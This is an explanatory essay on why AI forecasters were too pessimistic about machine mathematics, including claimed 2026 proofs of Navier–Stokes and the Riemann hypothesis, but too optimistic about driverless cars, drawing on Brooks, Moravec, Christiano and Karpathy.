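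A score can't keep doubling as it nears 100%, so it is better to extrapolate the odds of a correct answer. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% before o3 to 40% at the end of 2025, so the odds grew by a factor of about 33. Another factor of 33 gives 96% at the end of 2026, close to the actual score. But a forecaster who started from o3's 24% would have seen the odds only double in 2025 and predicted 58%. Extending a trend would have beaten most people's judgment here, but the forecast depends heavily on the starting point.

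### The mathematics forecast

The largest miss was in mathematics. According to Todd, the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 expected AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the seven that carry a $1 million Millennium Prize, in about 2054. The median a year earlier had been about 2050, so the date for mathematics moved slightly later, while the date for HLMI moved five years earlier, to 2042.

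AI solved the first one 21 months after the survey. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that smooth fluid motion in three dimensions can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether this could happen. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the proof and includes a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

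On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's Claude model, and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, two organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge steered the project toward a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

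The LEAP experts came closer. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Sarma and colleagues point out that a quarter of them gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less. It happened in 2026, which doesn't make a 60% forecast for 2040 wrong, but hardly anyone expected it so soon. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new insight. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

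The wording of a forecasting question can affect when it resolves, even if the question is about a theorem. The prize rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and then two years of acceptance by mathematicians before the institute considers an award, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem* (2026). A question that resolved only when the prize money was paid would stay open until late 2028 at the earliest, although both problems are solved.

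### Driving as a lower bound on general AI

These results haven't persuaded everyone that general AI is close, and some skeptics point to cars. Brooks's *AGI Has Been Delayed*, from May 2019, makes their argument most clearly. An AI with all the abilities of a person could drive a car, but driving doesn't require all of those abilities. Self-driving cars should therefore arrive first, and if they are decades away, AGI must be at least as far off.

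Brooks took his date for driverless cars from Chris Urmson, who by then ran the driverless vehicle company Aurora and expected the cars to spread over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks treated driving as a lower bound for AGI, which put AGI no earlier than 2049 to 2069. He considered that bound very low and expected AGI much later. He had given Martin Ford a date of 2200 for AGI and wished he had said 2300.

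The logic is sound if the definition of AGI includes driving. Someone who gives fully general driving a 40% chance by 2035 can't consistently give more than 40% to an AI that can do everything a person can. This applies to HLMI but not, at least not directly, to definitions of AGI that leave out physical skills.

Urmson's figure doesn't fit Brooks's argument well. A reader replied to Brooks with other interviews in which Urmson expected small services within five years and then a gradual spread over 30 to 50 years. Brooks answered that Urmson meant Level 5 by the later date, and that the early services would be something less. But how long it takes to replace the world's cars depends on factories and buyers as well as software. Brooks's bound depends on when a machine can drive as generally as a person, which could happen long before most trips are driverless.

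The argument also works in the other direction. If AGI arrived in 2035 by some other route, it could presumably drive, or design a system that could, so general driving would arrive in 2035 too. The bound would hold, since driving would not have come after AGI, but Urmson's estimate of 30 to 50 years would not have helped predict AGI. A forecaster whose two dates conflict can move AGI later or driving earlier, and Brooks's logic doesn't determine which. His case also needs the premise that engineers will have to solve driving by itself before they can build AGI.

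### Moravec's paradox

That premise seems natural because most adults can drive and hardly any can prove a new theorem. In the 1980s, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, warned against ranking tasks by how hard people find them. His observation, now called Moravec's paradox, was that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. The usual explanation is that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years improving perception and movement, which feel effortless because the brain does much of the work unconsciously, while abstract reasoning is recent, so people are bad at it and notice the effort.

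| Ability | Who can do it | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep lanes and overtake on a highway, with an engineer aboard | Most adults | 1994 |
| Drive the public around a Phoenix suburb with nobody at the wheel | Most adults | October 2020 |
| Win gold at the mathematical olympiad | A few dozen students a year | July 2025 |
| Settle the Navier–Stokes problem | Nobody in about 90 years | September 2026 |
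| Prove the Riemann hypothesis | Nobody in more than 160 years | November 2026 |
| Drive anywhere a typical driver can | Most adults | Not yet |

The last three rows contradict the idea that machines acquire abilities in order of how hard people find them. They also badly weaken the inference that progress in everything else will be late because driverless cars were. Twenty years of work on driving gave forecasters almost no evidence about when AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis. The rows don't disprove Brooks's lower bound, since an AI that proves theorems but can't drive everywhere still can't do everything.

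Moravec's paradox doesn't fully explain the order either. Robotaxis carried paying passengers years before AI won an olympiad medal. Driving is in the table three times, with dates that span more than 30 years, because its difficulty depends on how reliable the car must be and where it must drive. Mathematics could have several dates too, because AI now proves famous conjectures, but nobody has shown that it is better than mathematicians at deciding which conjectures are worth proving.

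### Driving as a case study

Karpathy draws a milder lesson from driving than Brooks does. He treats it as an example of how automation spreads. Driving went from lane keeping to supervised driving to robotaxis in a few cities, and people still did part of the work at each stage, even if only from a remote center. In his October 2025 interview with Patel, he expected office work to change similarly, with AI handling most of the routine cases and passing the rest to human supervisors. He thought AI agents would need about a decade before they could work like employees.

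In 2023, Christiano, who had just lost his bets on robotaxis, argued that the delay in driving was weak evidence about engineering or science. He thought driving could easily be as hard for a machine as either of them, for the reason Moravec gave. He also argued that driving requires unusually high reliability. Most driving is easy, and a driver's skill matters mainly in rare moments when there is no time to think. Software engineers, by contrast, can test their code and fix it before anyone uses it. In research, rare moments matter more as opportunities than as dangers, because one good idea makes up for many bad ones.

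Karpathy disagrees about software. In the interview he pointed out that a mistake in widely used code can expose millions of people's private data, so serious software also needs many nines of reliability. OpenAI's internal figures support him somewhat, since they show hardly any gain in reliability on short research tasks. Christiano also partly agrees. He thinks that in every use of AI, the gap between pretty good and good enough is larger than outsiders expect.

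Christiano's argument is stronger for most jobs, but Karpathy's is stronger for the hardest ones. An air traffic controller does little physical work but has seconds to react and must not fail, even in rare situations. LEAP's definition of AGI excludes robots but covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so jobs like this could delay AGI. An automated coder doesn't have to meet that standard, so driving is a better guide to the last jobs that AI masters than to the first.

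After following his bets for seven years, Christiano moved his AI forecasts only slightly later. He gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap copies of any human expert would. That was about the probability he wished he had given in his robotaxi bet. People who worked on driverless cars had tended to think such odds were too high, while the AGI researchers he most respected thought 30% was too low. This is weak evidence because he chose which researchers to respect, but insiders were clearly not making the same mistake in both fields.

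### Causes of the opposite errors

Part of the contrast disappears when the same kinds of forecasters are compared. Company heads were too early in both fields. By Todd's rule, AI leaders' predictions come true after one to three times the wait they announced. In 2015 Tesla promised full autonomy within three years, but it took about ten, more than three times as long, to give its first public rides without an employee in the car, and then only in one city. Forecasts by people without a commercial interest differed more between the two fields. Most of the experts Christiano consulted about cars were rightly cautious, but equally cautious people have since been wrong about AI.

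The most important difference is probably that an AI working on a math problem can try many times and keep only the successes, while a car can't retry a dangerous moment. Suppose an AI solves a problem in 1 of 100 attempts, the attempts are independent, and a computer can recognize a correct solution. With 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Now suppose a car handles 99 of 100 dangerous moments correctly. Its chance of getting through 300 of them without an error is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

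A failed attempt at a proof uses a little computing time and can be thrown away unseen, but a failed maneuver on the road can kill someone. It can also end the company, as a collision did to Cruise. Forecasters who had learned from driving to distrust systems that only sometimes succeed were therefore too pessimistic about subjects where a computer can check the answer. The same distrust would be right for work that nobody can check before a mistake does harm.

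Differences in available time and computing power widen the gap. A car must react within a fraction of a second using the computer it carries. Tesla tried to keep that computer below about 100 watts to preserve the car's range. Over ten hours of driving, a 100-watt computer uses about 2% of a 55-kilowatt-hour battery, while a 1,000-watt computer would use 18%. OpenAI had no such limit when it worked on Navier–Stokes. Its agents ran for about 88 hours, and there were 10,000 of them by the final stage. Running that many for the full 88 hours would have amounted to about a century of continuous work.

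OpenAI also spent roughly 1,000 times as much on that problem as on its earlier mathematical results, according to Hindustan Times. Few forecasters in 2024 would have considered that a company might suddenly put millions of dollars of computing into one theorem. Money helped driverless cars less. General Motors stopped funding Cruise after years of losses, and extra spending can make events that occur once in 10 million miles happen sooner only by putting more cars on the road.

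Physical rollout is the other large difference. A new model reaches millions of users on the day of its release, but adding robotaxis takes factories, depots and permits. The XPT asked about climate technology as well as AI. Machines removed 10,000 tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024; the superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high and the experts' was 60 times too high. Both groups also expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it turned out to be. In the same tournament, then, people were too optimistic about equipment that someone had to build and too pessimistic about software. These are only a few questions, but the pattern matches the difference between cars and AI tests.

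The two sets of forecasts also predict different things. The famous driving forecasts were about services people could use, while most of the scored AI forecasts are about tests. Tests leave out a lot of ordinary work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that real software projects involve incomplete information and coordination with others, which software tests lack. Epoch AI quotes Patel's remark that models are becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful only at the rate pessimists predict.

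Revenue is evidence against Patel's view, because customers don't pay for test scores. The revenue of the leading AI companies grew 4.8-fold in 2025, far faster than even the enthusiasts in the AI Digest survey had forecast. But most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds they were right. So AI is already more useful than most people expected, but it hasn't changed the economy as much as you might expect from its test scores.

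### What an early benchmark says about AGI

How much an early result should change a forecast of AGI depends on why it came early. Suppose that in the autumn of 2025 a forecaster expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath in five years and to reach AGI in 25 years, in 2050. AI passed 75% in about one year. If she thinks all progress is now four years ahead, her AGI date moves to 2046. If she thinks everything takes a fifth as long as she had believed, it moves to 2030. If she thinks AGI requires something that FrontierMath doesn't measure, such as learning on the job for years, it stays at 2050. The score is consistent with all three views, so she needs other reasons to choose between them.

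Accuracy in forecasting AI test scores doesn't show whose AGI date to trust, either. In the AI Digest survey, those who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Someone can also expect rapid progress on tests and still think AGI is decades away. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued publicly that AGI is decades away because he thinks test scores are weak evidence of how close it is. The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between accuracy on the XPT's short-term questions and views about long-term risks.

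Eighteen months is also a short record, and it contains fewer independent results than it seems to. Reasoning models and reinforcement learning raised scores in mathematics, coding and computer use together, so a forecaster who underestimated those methods missed on every question, and those misses are not much more evidence than a single miss.

Driverless cars also improved faster than expected in the year and a half between DARPA's two desert races. Anyone who scored forecasts then would probably have concluded that people were underestimating the technology, which was true for the next race but not for the next decade. AI's current progress is broader, because it includes revenue and real research as well as contest results, but nobody knows yet whether the remaining obstacles to AGI will be overcome as quickly as those in the races or as slowly as those that driverless cars faced afterward.

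The next large group of XPT questions closes in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the answers with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts overall gave it 3%. The AI specialists gave it 9%, but there were only five of them.
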